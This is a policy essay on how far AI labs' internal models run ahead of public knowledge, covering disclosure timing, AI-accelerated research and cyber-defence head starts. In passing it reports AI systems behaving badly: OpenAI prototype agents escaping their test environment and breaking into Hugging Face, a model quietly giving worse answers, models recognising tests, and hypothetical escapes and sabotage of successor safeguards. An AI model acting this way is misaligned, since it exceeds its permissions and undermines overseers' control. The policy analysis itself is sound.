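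Fable 5 treats questions about building cutting-edge AI in the same way. At first it gave deliberately worse answers without telling the user, but Anthropic changed this after developers protested. Customers therefore can't easily find out how good the model is at AI research, which they would need to know to judge whether it could speed up progress inside Anthropic.

Counting from 24 February, the public waited 15 weeks for a model of this tier and had official word of it for only the last nine. The true lead was longer, because the model existed before staff began to use it widely. But the February version was an early one, so Anthropic must have spent part of the first six weeks finishing the model. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that public AI trails the frontier by a few months at most. Their estimate fits this case fairly well for general abilities, where the lead was modest by June.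 On an index that combines many tests, Fable 5 scored four points above Claude Opus 4.8, the next-best model. The estimate fits less well for hacking, where Anthropic still restricted access after the public release.

CSET found that companies often use new models to advance their AI research before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the usual period of internal use at weeks or months, which companies spend on safety testing, evaluation and further improvement. In a summary that appears with *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, IAPS gives the lead as months and says internal systems may be significantly ahead of public ones, particularly in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology. Companies restrict public access most tightly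 in some of these fields, so customers can't easily check how far ahead the internal systems are.

### Proofs from models that nobody can buy

OpenAI has published mathematics produced by its models without releasing the models themselves. In early October, after September's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, it released 722 mathematics papers. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they came from a model the company had not released. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the collection "the beginning, not the completion".

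In December OpenAI posted six more papers, this time on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any smooth space with the same basic shape as a four-dimensional sphere can be smoothly transformed into the standard one. The papers describe an "exotic" sphere, constructed by OpenAI's model, that cannot be transformed this way. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the proof-checking program Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers argue that there are infinitely many.

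Outsiders can learn a lot about this result. In *AI稱推翻四維龐加萊猜想 6篇待審*, the Taiwanese journalist 范 (2026) describes a 177-page main paper, which relies on Khovanov homology (a tool from knot theory), and a Lean proof that takes a different route. Ciprian Manolescu, a Stanford mathematician, told Nature that he was excited because the argument contains new ideas and uses some of his own work. Specialists can study the papers, and anyone with the right software can rerun the Lean check.

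They can learn much less about the model, which 范 identifies only as an undisclosed internal one. A proof shows that the model can do at least this much, perhaps with human help. It doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much computing the successful one needed or how far people steered the work. It also gives little idea of whether the same model could design a better AI system or break into a hospital's network, which would matter far more to the hospital than the mathematics.

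OpenAI also chose which ability to show. Proving a famous theorem is good publicity, and publishing the proof doesn't give competitors the training method. A new way of breaking into computers would be much more awkward to publish, so mathematics is probably the area where outsiders can best judge unreleased models. Even so, these papers are evidence that a company can reveal a capability without selling it. A gradualist who wanted early notice that AI could do original mathematics got it from the proofs, without access to the model.

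### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A laboratory's lead depends on how fast its research moves and how long it waits before a release. If research doubled in speed, a laboratory would make as much progress in a 15-week delay as it used to make in 30 weeks.

In October 2026 Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant "end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 per cent of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did roughly three quarters of the work rose from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September. However, about 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from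 a person. If the last two figures cover the same changes, at least 79 per cent of them involved both heavy use of AI and repeated human help.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview with the Financial Times on 29 November, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, explains that the term here means AI systems help researchers design new models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

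Both statements could be true, because AI can contribute to progress without accelerating it. Suppose that each new advance takes twice as much research work as the one before, and that AI doubles the work a laboratory can do. Progress would continue at the old pace, but AI would still be a major factor, since without it the pace would have halved. Amdahl's law also limits the gain from speeding up only part of the work. Doubling the speed of a third of it makes the whole job only 1.2 times as fast, which would be hard to distinguish from the normal variation between successive models.

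The interview also took place weeks after the report, and the situation may have changed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they probably share much of the same underlying research, since Faisal describes them as variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth. Releases are also a poor measure of progress. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon was Google's first proprietary model above its smaller Flash class in more than seven months. It scored 23 points higher on the testing firm's index than the previous such model, and 12 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Someone who followed only Google's larger models would have seen nothing for seven months and then a large improvement, even if progress inside the laboratory had been smooth.

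Google also had reasons to present the matter differently to different audiences. A safety report is more reassuring if research isn't accelerating. But Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year and would like investors to believe AI is improving quickly. These incentives don't make either statement false, but they are a reason to want better data than either provides.

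Anthropic faced a similar question in April, because Mythos Preview had improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend predicted. The company attributed the extra gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded, "with less confidence than for any prior model", that the model did not cross its threshold for automated research, which is compressing two years of progress into one. That threshold is high enough that a laboratory whose research had become one and a half times as fast could truthfully report being below it.

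The most useful evidence would be a comparison of the finished results, rather than the lines of code, produced by research teams with the newest models and by similar teams without them. Laboratories could also publish each year how much computing power they need to reach a fixed level of ability. If that amount began to fall much faster than before, and the number of researchers and experiments had not risen enough to explain it, AI would be the most likely cause. A company could collect both kinds of data without releasing a model.

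Chan and colleagues propose tracking the capital share of research spending, the part spent on things like computers rather than people. If AI were replacing researchers, this share should rise. But it would also rise if a company bought more chips, as all the large ones are doing, so a rise would be weak evidence by itself. They also want to know whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and whether human oversight can keep up. Google's 88 per cent doesn't show whether oversight can keep up, because a person who has to guide a change repeatedly may or may not understand it well.

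### Secrecy or ordinary delay?

The table compares the cases with at least some dates available. The first date is when staff are known to have had the model, which may have existed earlier.

| Case | Known internally | Known publicly | Released | Who chose the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | By 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | To partners on 7 April; related public model, Fable 5, on 9 June | Anthropic |
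| OpenAI's prototype in the Hugging Face incident | May or June 2026 | 21 July 2026 | No release planned | OpenAI, after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unknown | 30 September 2026 | To selected users by 30 September; more widely on 13 October or later | Google |
| OpenAI's model behind the 722 papers | Unknown | Early October 2026, through its results | Not by 7 October; later status unknown | OpenAI |
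| OpenAI's model behind the Poincaré result | Unknown | Early December 2026, through its results | Not by early December | OpenAI |

Most of the public's wait for the two models that led to products was ordinary delay. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks into the 15-week wait, and it needed part of those six weeks for testing. Google's announcement post, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), described Argon as "rolling out soon", and wider release followed at least 13 days later. Artificial Analysis published test scores for Argon on the day of the announcement, so outsiders had an independent measure of the model before most of them could use it. It is unknown how long Google's staff had been using Argon by then.

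Ordinary delay can still give a company an advantage, because its staff can use the new model to work on the next one while customers wait. CSET found that staff often do this. A hospital that hears about a model in April and can buy it in June is two months behind on access, and by then it may be even further behind the laboratory's best model.

Secrecy explains much more of what outsiders don't know about how companies use the models. For three of the five models, outsiders don't even know when staff first had access. Anthropic described its internal use of Mythos Preview in unusual detail, though with redactions, but no law or company policy required it to announce the model in April. On automated AI research, CSET notes that public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

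Nobody can calculate what share of the whole gap comes from secrecy, because the table can include only models that somebody revealed. If a company used a model for months and then replaced it without disclosing it, the model would not appear. OpenAI's prototype might well be missing too if its agents had stayed inside their test environment.

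## When does evidence arrive too late to act on?

An AI company's lead over public knowledge can be harmless or disastrous, depending on how quickly outsiders can respond once they learn of a capability and how soon that capability could hurt someone outside the company.

### The timing condition

Let V be the visibility lag, which ends when outsiders who could respond learn of a capability, and R the response lag, which ends when a protective measure takes effect. Let D be the time from when the capability first exists until it can do serious harm outside the laboratory. A response that depends on evidence comes in time only if

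V + R ≤ D.

If outsiders hear about a capability after two months and need another four to protect themselves, they will be ready only if it cannot do serious harm for at least six months. Even then, their protective measures might not work.

The visibility lag includes both the time a developer takes to discover what its model can do and the time it then takes to tell others. A disclosure rule shortens only the second, and discovery can also be slow. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that developers may miss dangerous ones because models have become better at recognising when they are being tested. Anthropic admitted that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

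The response lag covers everything from understanding the evidence to getting thousands of organisations to act on it. Political disagreement lengthens it, and a plan agreed in advance shortens it.

Gradualists expect D to be long for most of AI's effects, because adoption is slow. V and R could then total a year or more without much danger. But D is much shorter for harms that don't depend on adoption. A thief can use a stolen model as soon as he has enough computers to run it, and an accident can happen the first time staff test a new model. Better security and containment lengthen D. If the danger is misuse by customers, keeping a model off the market also lengthens D, but doing this in secret may lengthen V just as much.

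In the Hugging Face incident, V was longer than D. The break-in had begun by 11 July 2026, and the public learned on 21 July that OpenAI's models were responsible. V and D both start when OpenAI's prototype gained the ability, so V was at least ten days longer regardless of when that happened. No response that relied on public knowledge could have been fast enough to prevent the intrusion. Hugging Face's own staff knew sooner, but only because of the attack.

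### From Mythos Preview to a government response

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June, 56 days later. He had withdrawn an earlier version over worries that it would make American AI companies less competitive. The order gave officials until 1 August, 116 days after the announcement, to design a voluntary framework for showing the government powerful models before release.

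The table shows roughly how far AI might advance during such a delay. If a capability doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* months.

| Period | Length | Growth if capability doubles every 5 months | Growth if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement to executive order | 56 days | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Announcement to framework deadline | 116 days | 1.7-fold | 14-fold |
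| Start of Anthropic's internal use to framework deadline | 158 days | 2.1-fold | 37-fold |
| Three months of secrecy, then 116 days | About 207 days | 2.6-fold | 110-fold |

The third row adds the 42 days of internal use before the announcement. The last row shows a hypothetical case in which the company kept quiet for three months instead. Those three months multiply the growth by about 1.5 at the slower rate and by eight at the faster rate, so secrecy matters far more when progress is fast.

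Doubling every five months is slightly faster than the recent trend. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reported in August 2026 that the length of the software tasks models can complete had been doubling roughly every seven months. Doubling every month represents a future in which AI has greatly accelerated AI research. In the institute's most worrying scenarios, jumps as large as Mythos happen every week or even every day. The institute found mixed evidence of any acceleration so far. Anthropic's tests showed a steeper trend since the Mythos models, but the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speedup.

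Doubling a model's capability does not necessarily double the harm it can do. Suppose, for illustration, that breaking into a certain hospital's network takes eight hours of skilled work. A model that can manage five hours of such work will fail, but doubling that to ten will let it succeed. If the break-in takes 20 hours, the model will fail even after the doubling. Defenders' tools improve as well, but they help only if defenders can get them.

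The response lag also depends on what counts as a response. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing could start looking for flaws on the day of the announcement. The government was influencing releases before its framework was ready. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group on 26 June at the government's request. That was 80 days after the Mythos announcement.

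The lag was much longer if measured by when the public could read the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials met the August deadline but would not disclose the contents or say when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. By then 189 days had passed. A secret framework may change what AI companies do, but hospitals can't use it to decide what to prepare for.

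Governments can also act quickly. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a Commerce Department order at 5:21 pm on 12 June that used export controls to bar all foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone that night. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so the response lag was probably three days at most.

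Acting so quickly had drawbacks. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and argued that the technique was narrow and would produce similar results with other companies' public models. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government withdrew the controls about 18 days after imposing them, after the company added safeguards. The government could act fast because it already had the legal power and because Fable 5 was on sale, so people could probe its safeguards.

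### How strong should the evidence be?

Time spent gathering evidence counts towards V or R, so a higher standard of proof makes the timing condition harder to meet. But acting on weak evidence can produce bad rules. Bengio and colleagues call this tradeoff the "evidence dilemma".

In September 2024, during a dispute over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, 17 researchers, including Narayanan, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard, because major legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers don't understand the risks. They also called for more transparency, suggested that a registry of capable models might help, and wanted an early warning system that combined tests inside laboratories with monitoring after release. However, they left open what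 companies should report and to whom.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a danger could help the other side in a lawsuit, so some staff don't write such emails. A clean record also proves little about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth.

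Outside researchers can correct some of this bias, but only for models they can test. If legislators reject a rule for internal-only models because nobody has shown that these models are dangerous, they may be treating a lack of evidence caused by secrecy as a sign of safety.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive, for example, while requiring nutrition labels is about process. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which can produce the missing knowledge. They want the first AI rules to produce evidence, and list 15 goals for them. These include registering the most advanced models with the government even if the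 developer never deploys them externally, assessing their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

They also point to early research on the ozone layer and global warming, in which scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it. The predictions gave people a reason to look for it. This supports Short's case for deliberate monitoring.

The usual argument against acting early is that early rules can lock in mistakes. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may entrench measures that don't work. For example, some rules use computing-power thresholds to decide which models they cover, and Bommasani and colleagues found no solid evidence for the thresholds that the European Union and the Biden administration chose. Companies can also outgrow their own rules. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy to put less weight on whether a model had crossed a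 fixed line and more on the overall risk. A legislature would probably have needed much longer to make that change.

This objection is weaker against rules that only require information. A badly designed form wastes time and may draw attention to the wrong dangers, but it doesn't keep a useful product off the market. Legislators can also give such a rule an expiry date, as Marchant and Stevens suggest. Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the downside of registration "practically negligible", since details of an unreleased model may be valuable to competitors and spies. They answer the fear that reporting will lead to heavier regulation by pointing out that this would happen only if policymakers concluded from the reports that it was necessary.

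Waiting can also lead to lock-in. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for assessing risks early because early choices about governance can shape a technology for a long time. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's hurried actions in the summer of 2026 amounted to a licensing system that Congress had never authorised. The Institute for Progress fears that if serious risks from automated AI research appear before anyone has planned for them, public pressure could lead to crude measures such as a ban on data centres.

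Casper and colleagues have the stronger case on unreleased models. They and Bommasani's group agree that governments need more information, and differ mainly on whether to require it by law now or study the details first. More study can't reveal much about models that only their developers can examine. The demand for strong evidence is more convincing for bans and limits on research, which could do a lot of damage if the fears behind them were wrong.

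### Waiting for harm or measuring capability

An evidence-triggered rule can apply once AI has harmed someone, or once a test shows that a model has a specified capability. A harm trigger cannot satisfy the timing condition. A capability must be able to do harm before it does any, so if harm is what reveals it, V is at least as long as D, and any response lag makes V + R greater than D.

Such a rule can still protect later victims, and it works well for faults in ordinary products, where early harms are small and recoverable. But it can take effect before a model's release only if the unreleased model has already hurt somebody, as OpenAI's prototype did.

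A capability trigger can work before release, because a developer can test a model during training. V then shrinks to the time needed to run the test and report the result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepts this type of evidence, including simulations and tests in which people try to make a system misbehave. Bommasani and colleagues also accept it, and they propose a blueprint that would match policy responses to possible developments, including specific capabilities as well as demonstrated harms. People who disagree about how likely a development is could still agree on what to do if it happened.

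A near miss can also be a trigger. For example, an OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet use in late May 2026, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report it immediately, any measure that took less than six weeks could have been in place before the break-in.

The rule also needs a threshold low enough to leave time for the response. If capability doubles every *T* months while people respond, the threshold can be no higher than the dangerous level divided by 2^((V + R)/*T*), with V and R also in months. Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview came 158 days before the framework deadline. For a delay of that length, the rule must apply at about half the dangerous level if capability doubles every five months, and at less than 3 per cent if it doubles every month. At half the dangerous level, a regulator has reasonably good grounds for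 concern. At 3 per cent, the rule would probably catch many harmless models, and the case for acting would rest on a long extrapolation. When progress is that fast, a government can't both insist on strong evidence and act in time unless it makes V and R much shorter.

Developers may also struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that they could no longer measure its limits. The company had to rely more on trends in performance, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and on the impressions of its staff. The wording of a threshold can also make it hard to apply. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could "significantly help" a capable team develop new biological or chemical weapons. The company conceded that many models already do this in a literal sense, by making such people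 more productive. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold in the sense it intended, and said it would probably rewrite the policy. Anthropic was interpreting its own rule to judge its own model, though its reading may well be sensible.

A list of triggers can also leave out the ability that turns out to matter. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, did not require the company to hold back Mythos Preview, despite the model's hacking skills. The Institute for Progress wants the government to work with companies now on thresholds and responses for automated AI research, without committing anyone to use them. It thinks the planning itself would be valuable because rapid gains might come with little warning.

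The executive order of June 2026 already provides for a kind of capability trigger, a classified test of hacking ability that determines which models its framework covers. But the framework is voluntary, and under it developers give the government access to a model shortly before they share it with others. A model used only inside the company might therefore never be tested.

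## Can society prepare for a capability it has not seen?

People can put some defences in place before they know what a new model can do. A hospital with offline backups can restore its records after a break-in, whether the attacker was a person or an AI system that no outsider had heard of. In the timing condition, V + R ≤ D, the visibility lag doesn't matter here because the hospital responded before the capability existed. Other defences require people to know about the specific capability, or even to use the model that has it, so work on them can't start until the laboratory tells someone.

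### General and specific defences

Multi-factor authentication is a general defence against hacking. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so an attacker can't log in with a stolen password alone, however it was stolen. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) recommends such controls, safer default settings and thorough logs because they help even if a patch arrives late.

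A patch is more specific, since it corrects one flaw in one program. Once people install it, attackers can't use that flaw, but somebody has to find the flaw before anyone can write the patch. If a new model finds flaws that experts and older models miss, software makers need that model, or one about as good, to know what to fix.

Biological defences divide in a similar way. A respirator filters particles out of the air whatever the pathogen, so a government can stockpile respirators without knowing which disease is coming. Screening is more specific, because companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous pathogens. If a model can design a working virus with an unfamiliar sequence, the screeners must learn of this before they can change what they look for.

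Even general defences benefit from a warning, because they cost money and organisations put them off. In December 2026 The Record reported, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, that US officials were urging a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, because of unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use. Anthropic put out a joint statement about the switch on 2 December. A bank can replace its encryption without knowing the details of the discoveries, but it might have waited years without the warning.

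### What the Institute for Progress proposes

The Institute for Progress (IFP) set out a resilience programme in August 2026 as part of its plan for automated AI research. It defines AI resilience as the ability to withstand and recover from major disruptions caused by AI. The plan responded to calls for "pacing", or limiting the speed of automated AI research. IFP argues that greater resilience could raise the threshold at which pacing becomes necessary, because a given model does less damage to a society with good defences. It says Mythos need not have led the government to restrict deployment if computer systems had been highly secure and defenders had been able to patch them rapidly.

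That gives people who dislike restrictions a good reason to spend heavily on defence. But the threshold rises only for harms that the defences address, and only if governments build those defences in time.

IFP's largest cybersecurity proposal is Operation Patchlight, a three-year national effort to find and patch flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Those who defend critical infrastructure would get AI security tools and free computing power. Another proposal, the Great Refactor, would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents common memory errors. This would remove whole classes of flaws, including ones nobody has found, so it is closer to a general defence. IFP also wants internet, cloud and financial companies to pool their data to spot AI-run campaigns against thousands of targets.

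Its biological programme starts with a law requiring DNA makers to screen both customers and orders. It would spend $80 million a year on an early warning system that sequences all the genetic material in samples from travellers, wastewater and clinics, so it can detect pathogens nobody was testing for. The government would also stockpile respirators and medicines, keep spare manufacturing capacity ready, promise to buy broad-spectrum antivirals, and run large trials of ways to clean indoor air, such as far-ultraviolet light.

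IFP is much less hopeful about biology than about software. Attackers are held back mainly by a lack of information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders are held back more by the need for factories and physical infrastructure. Attacks also cost less and take less time to prepare than defences. IFP acknowledges that experts still disagree about whether AI would help a novice make a biological weapon, and that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025. But it says that models have since improved on every biology benchmark and that defences take time to build.

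If IFP is right, disclosure is less useful in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can do a lot with three months' warning, but nobody can build a vaccine factory or refit ventilation across a country's schools that quickly. Governments would have to pay for most of this work before any laboratory reported a dangerous capability.

### The defenders' head start

A laboratory can let defenders use a new model before attackers have anything similar. The defenders can then find and repair flaws in their own software, leaving fewer for attackers to find later. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, which included more than 40 organisations besides its launch partners.

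After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Progress was slower with open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Someone usually had to reproduce a serious flaw and check that it was real before reporting it, and patching one took two weeks on average.

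The backlog then grew. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) calculated from Anthropic's public ledger in September that fewer than one in ten of 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer. The ledger marked 202 as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the total at 37,966 in November, with 217 fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a higher count of fixes from Anthropic at the end of November, with 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. Anthropic's tallies had also disagreed in September, when its dashboard showed 421 patches, about twice as many as its ledger.

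Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. Some of the criticism is fair, but the low counts seem to leave out flaws that partners such as Mozilla repaired in their own products. Many of the unfixed flaws may also matter little. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude judged 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. VulnCheck knew of only two exploited flaws whose discovery could be attributed to Anthropic.

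Still, early access helps people much less if they can't act on it. Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, where it employs the engineers and can change the code at any time. An unpaid maintainer who receives 30 reports has neither advantage. If Operation Patchlight goes ahead, it should probably spend more on people to check and install fixes than on finding more flaws.

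### Gold Eagle

The US government tried to organise this work through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. The executive order of June 2026 directed three departments to create it. According to the law firm McDonald Hopkins, the body was meant to coordinate scanning, confirm that flaws are real, and decide which patches to prioritise and distribute. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it was already operating when officials announced it in July. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and open-source software providers take part.

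A clearinghouse can help because companies with similar models tend to find the same flaws. By November, Anthropic had marked about 1,654 of its findings as duplicates, nearly eight times as many as it had marked as fixed. If everyone reports to one place, a maintainer might receive one confirmed report of each flaw instead of several unchecked ones, and might receive the most dangerous flaws first.

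But companies join Gold Eagle voluntarily, and it can pass on only what somebody reports. If a laboratory used an internal-only model to find flaws in other companies' software, the clearinghouse would hear about them only if the laboratory chose to report them.

### When did other models catch up?

IFP estimated that Chinese models and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) were about eight months behind the frontier. It expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to prepare.

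A strong candidate arrived sooner, on 14 August, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. An AI governance researcher in Beijing told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety reasons for such a delay before. The delay was about as long as an open-source maintainer needed, on average, to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

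In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that simple tricks defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. If they are right about the model's abilities, Glasswing's partners had a head start of about 20 weeks, from 7 April to the end of August.

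Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so measurements from other sources are useful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test how well models can hack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open models with closed ones, which people can use only through their developers. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* covers GLM-5.3's predecessor. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from Epoch AI.

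| Assessment | Open models | Months behind closed models in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, published tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| NIST | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 was probably a little weaker than Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) similarly reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. It completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

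IFP's forecast was roughly right about the capability but put the date too late. A model close to Mythos Preview was available to anyone about four months before the end of the year. AISI points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or monitor how people use it.

These lags measure how far open models trail closed models that companies had already announced or released, so the lag behind what a laboratory uses internally is longer.

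### What secrecy does to the head start

If Anthropic had used Mythos Preview for its own work and told nobody, little might have changed for several months, because most attackers would have had no such model either. But when GLM-5.3 came out, software makers and criminals would have begun searching for flaws on the same day, and the defenders would have lost their entire 20-week head start.

Secrecy might also have delayed GLM-5.3 or a model like it. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and they can't do this with a model they can't query. IFP cites an industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. But a laboratory can keep most of the protection against distillation by giving access only to vetted partners, as Anthropic did, and the partners can meanwhile repair their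 software. If the concern is hacking, total secrecy seems no better than this, unless the partners can't keep the model secure.

Theft makes secrecy worse because it gives the thief, rather than the defenders, a head start. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that governments that don't recognise an emerging threat may not take defensive measures in time. It adds that a stolen model might keep improving itself or other systems, so it could become more dangerous than it was when stolen.

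A laboratory could also describe a capability without sharing the model. Defenders would then have a reason to take general measures sooner and to search their code with weaker models that they can already buy. Anthropic reported, for example, that customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because businesses were repairing their own code. Defenders using weaker models would still miss the most sophisticated flaws, which may be the ones that a stronger model exploits.

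### Harms that hardening does not address

Better-defended hospitals and power companies would limit the damage from an AI system that escaped its developer's control, but defenses outside the company can't stop a system from misbehaving inside the laboratory. For example, IFP notes that a model in charge of developing its successors could undermine the safeguards planned for them.

The company also might not be able to switch off an escaped model. OpenAI could shut down its agents' model after the Hugging Face incident because the model still ran on OpenAI's servers. IFP fears that a future model might copy its weights to rented computers and run there for weeks or months. IFP wants the government to build a highly secure data centre where developers could test such models. The research organisation RAND estimates that a small proof of concept would cost $37–50 million.

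Narayanan and Kapoor again propose monitoring and limited access to deal with loss of control. This is sensible, and tighter limits might have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face. But when a model is used only internally, its developer sets the limits, checks whether they work and decides when to relax them, often while competing to finish the next model first.

Hardening also does little about concentrated power, since a company can use better AI to gain an advantage without breaking into anything. IFP calls this risk speculative but gives historical parallels. Tobacco companies, for example, knew more about the effects of smoking than the public did and used their large budgets to deceive people.

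The gradualists would rely on competition, open models and several regulators, and they expect public AI to catch up within months anyway. This is reassuring if progress stays near its recent pace. At one doubling every five months, a company with an eight-month lead has about three times its rivals' capability. If its AI research sped up to one doubling a month and its lead stayed at eight months, it would have 256 times their capability.

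## What do gradualists and others want laboratories to disclose?

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position with the *AI 2027* team in a November 2025 article in Asterisk. They think developers of the most advanced AI should have to be open about their safety measures and should publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe to use. Independent auditors should test the systems regularly during training and at the end. Whistleblowers should get stronger protection, and outside researchers should get safe harbours, meaning promises that a company won't sue them or close their accounts for testing its models in good faith. Governments should hire enough experts to follow the industry and coordinate defences that AI companies can't set up themselves.

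The authors also want some information to reach the public quickly, because they fear a secret leap in capability. The information includes the latest capability trends, the rules companies try to teach their models, the methods they use to control them, safety incidents and relevant test results.

These measures suit a resilience strategy because they produce evidence without stopping anyone from building a model. An audit might slow a training run a little, but the authors don't propose letting auditors halt one.

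Some of the measures do nothing about internal-only models. A safe harbour, for example, doesn't help researchers who have no access to the model. Audits during training are more promising, because every model is trained whether or not its developer later sells it. Training would then be the disclosure trigger, the event that starts a duty to report. But the proposals don't define "quickly" or specify what a company would have to measure to report a capability trend.

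### What to count inside a laboratory

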